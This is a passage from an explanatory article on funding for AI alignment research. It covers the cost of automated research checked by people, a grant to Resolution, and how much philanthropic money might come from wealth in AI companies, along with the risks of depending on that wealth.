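Doing the same work by hand would cost about $42,000 if it took a researcher a month, so automation saves a lot of money. But people's time is still five-sixths of the bill. The table shows two ways to reduce it.

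| Change | AI attempts | Human checks | Cost of a sound result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 at $200 | 10 at $1,000 | $12,000 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | 10 at $20 | 10 at $1,000 | $10,200 |
| An automatic test rejects 80% of the unsound attempts | 10 at $200 | 2.8 at $1,000 | $4,800 |

The automatic test saves four times as much as the cheaper AI. This is roughly why Resolution's founders think theory and automation should be combined. They write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, because a more principled approach makes it easier to tell which directions of automated research are promising. Alternating between theory and experiment also gives them two ways to screen out false progress. They warn that their theories will be simplified, so even a correct proof would leave some doubt about real systems.

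The table's figures hold only if researchers catch every mistake. If they miss 5% of the unsound attempts, they accept 0.45 unsound results for every sound one, so nearly a third of what they accept is wrong. With the automatic test, the proportion falls to about 8%. Mistakes are especially harmful in alignment because other researchers may build on them, and because there may be no safe way to discover them by testing the result on a superintelligence.

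The cost of a sound result also doesn't measure its importance. Resolution's founders think the best human researchers are still much better than AI systems at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They hope to collect examples of this judgement and train AI systems on them. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honestly trying to help. If they are wrong to bet on automation, the compute will produce a lot of competent work on unimportant questions.

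### The money that may be coming

Coefficient Giving could not easily pay for the next stage by itself. It gave away more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and by September 2026 it was on course to give $2 billion that year. The $2 billion covers all its causes, including global health and animal welfare, and in July it raised its 2026 allocation to charities that GiveWell recommends to $1 billion. Resolution's grant is about 8% of the $2 billion, so a grant ten times as large would take about 80%.

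Resolution's founders hope that newly rich donors will help. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) highlighted how much money these donors might have. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company had a generous scheme for matching employees' donations. Most of this wealth is in shares that the owners cannot easily sell until the companies go public.

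In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the total at around $400 billion. If the donors gave away 10% of it each year, they would give about $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. He thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that the real amount could be far higher or lower, because it depends on the value of two companies and on how quickly new donors start to give.

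In the same discussion, Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that rich people have usually given away only 1 to 1.5% a year. Many put money in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Private foundations must pay out 5% a year. The table applies these rates to Berger's total and to half of it.

| Share given away each year | From $400 billion | From $200 billion |
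|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $20 billion |

Reich also saw a reason the estimate might be too low, which is that people who expect AI to bring either disaster or abundance within ten or twenty years have little reason to save their money. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion, with the caveats that this is all speculative and that donors may not honour their pledges.

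The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than 0.5% of its $220 billion stake. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, and a 5% annual payout would then be $11 billion. Only part of that would go to alignment. The foundation is interested in what it calls AI resilience, which overlaps with some of Coefficient Giving's AI work, but it has also hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead a programme on using AI to prevent and treat disease.

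Even a small share of donors' giving could transform the field. If donors gave away $40 billion a year and put 2% of it into alignment, the field would get $800 million a year, equal to five grants the size of Resolution's. If they gave the lowest figure in the table, 2% would be $60 million, less than half of one such grant.

### Depending on what AI companies are worth

These estimates can change quickly. In April, investors offered to buy into Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. By September, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reported that a listing that year could value the company at $2 trillion. The founders' pledge of 80% would be worth far more at that valuation, even with no new promises. The Inquirer article also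 said OpenAI might not list until 2027, while Smith had expected both companies to list in 2026.

Effective altruists have counted on such wealth before. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recalls the collapse of FTX. A repeat of the fraud is unlikely, because Anthropic and OpenAI are real businesses with large revenues. But if their share prices fell, charities could again be unable to pay people they had hired because they expected a grant.

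*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on what AI companies are worth. But most of what Coefficient Giving has given away so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Many people expect Anthropic's founders and employees to give through Coefficient Giving, which would tie more of its money to the value of AI companies.

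Gifts of AI shares, like a budget set as a percentage of AI spending, will probably be largest when AI is improving quickly. But if AI turned out to be dangerous, a serious accident or a law against training larger models might halve the shares' value just when governments and the public wanted more research. By Berger's estimate, that would take $20 billion a year away from philanthropy. Donors whose fortunes are in AI shares would also lose money from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They might support it anyway, and Amodei has called for a slowdown while running an AI company. But a charity that relies on such donors has a reason to avoid discussing a halt, and Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies so that they could speak freely.

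Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation" and expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. If he is right, the field would not depend on one funder's opinions, but the new donors could still all lose money at the same time.

### Whether the field could use it

Asterisk's editors expected the money to arrive faster than anyone could absorb it. Berger was less worried because people have already created one Gates Foundation, though he thought creating five would be a huge task. But alignment is a much smaller field than global health and has fewer organisations that can take a large grant. At $1.07 million per person per year, the middle figure for Resolution's whole grant, $800 million would employ about 750 people for a year, enough to staff 15 organisations of 50 people each.

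Each of those organisations would need leaders. Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the main obstacles to spending more. They plan to hire people who can already work without much supervision, so somebody else will have to train the next group. AISI's fund eased the shortage slightly by paying people who already had jobs, laboratories and students. A donor who repeated the fund's first round every year would spend only $36 million annually, but might find future leaders for larger organisations.

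Reich noticed a similar difficulty among donors. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff, but they can usually manage only two of the three. He suggested that they give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which employ the staff for them. These organisations still have to find enough good projects, however, and in 2016 Karnofsky's staff had more money than projects they could quickly investigate.

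If more money is coming, existing funders have a reason to spend sooner, because later donors can pay for later projects and a funder with a fixed fortune gains less by saving it. Berger has said Coefficient Giving wants to speed up in response. The grant to Resolution fits this reasoning because it funds an organisation that might be able to use a billion dollars by the time a donor offers it.

Compute is the easiest thing to buy quickly, but people still have to check what it produces. In the example above, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year and spends four hours checking each attempt can check 500, which use only $100,000 of compute. Spending $1 billion a year this way would take 10,000 researchers, or 2,800 with the automatic test, which is still far more than Resolution plans to hire. If each attempt cost $20,000 instead of $200, then 100 researchers would be enough even without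 the test, provided they could still check each attempt in four hours.
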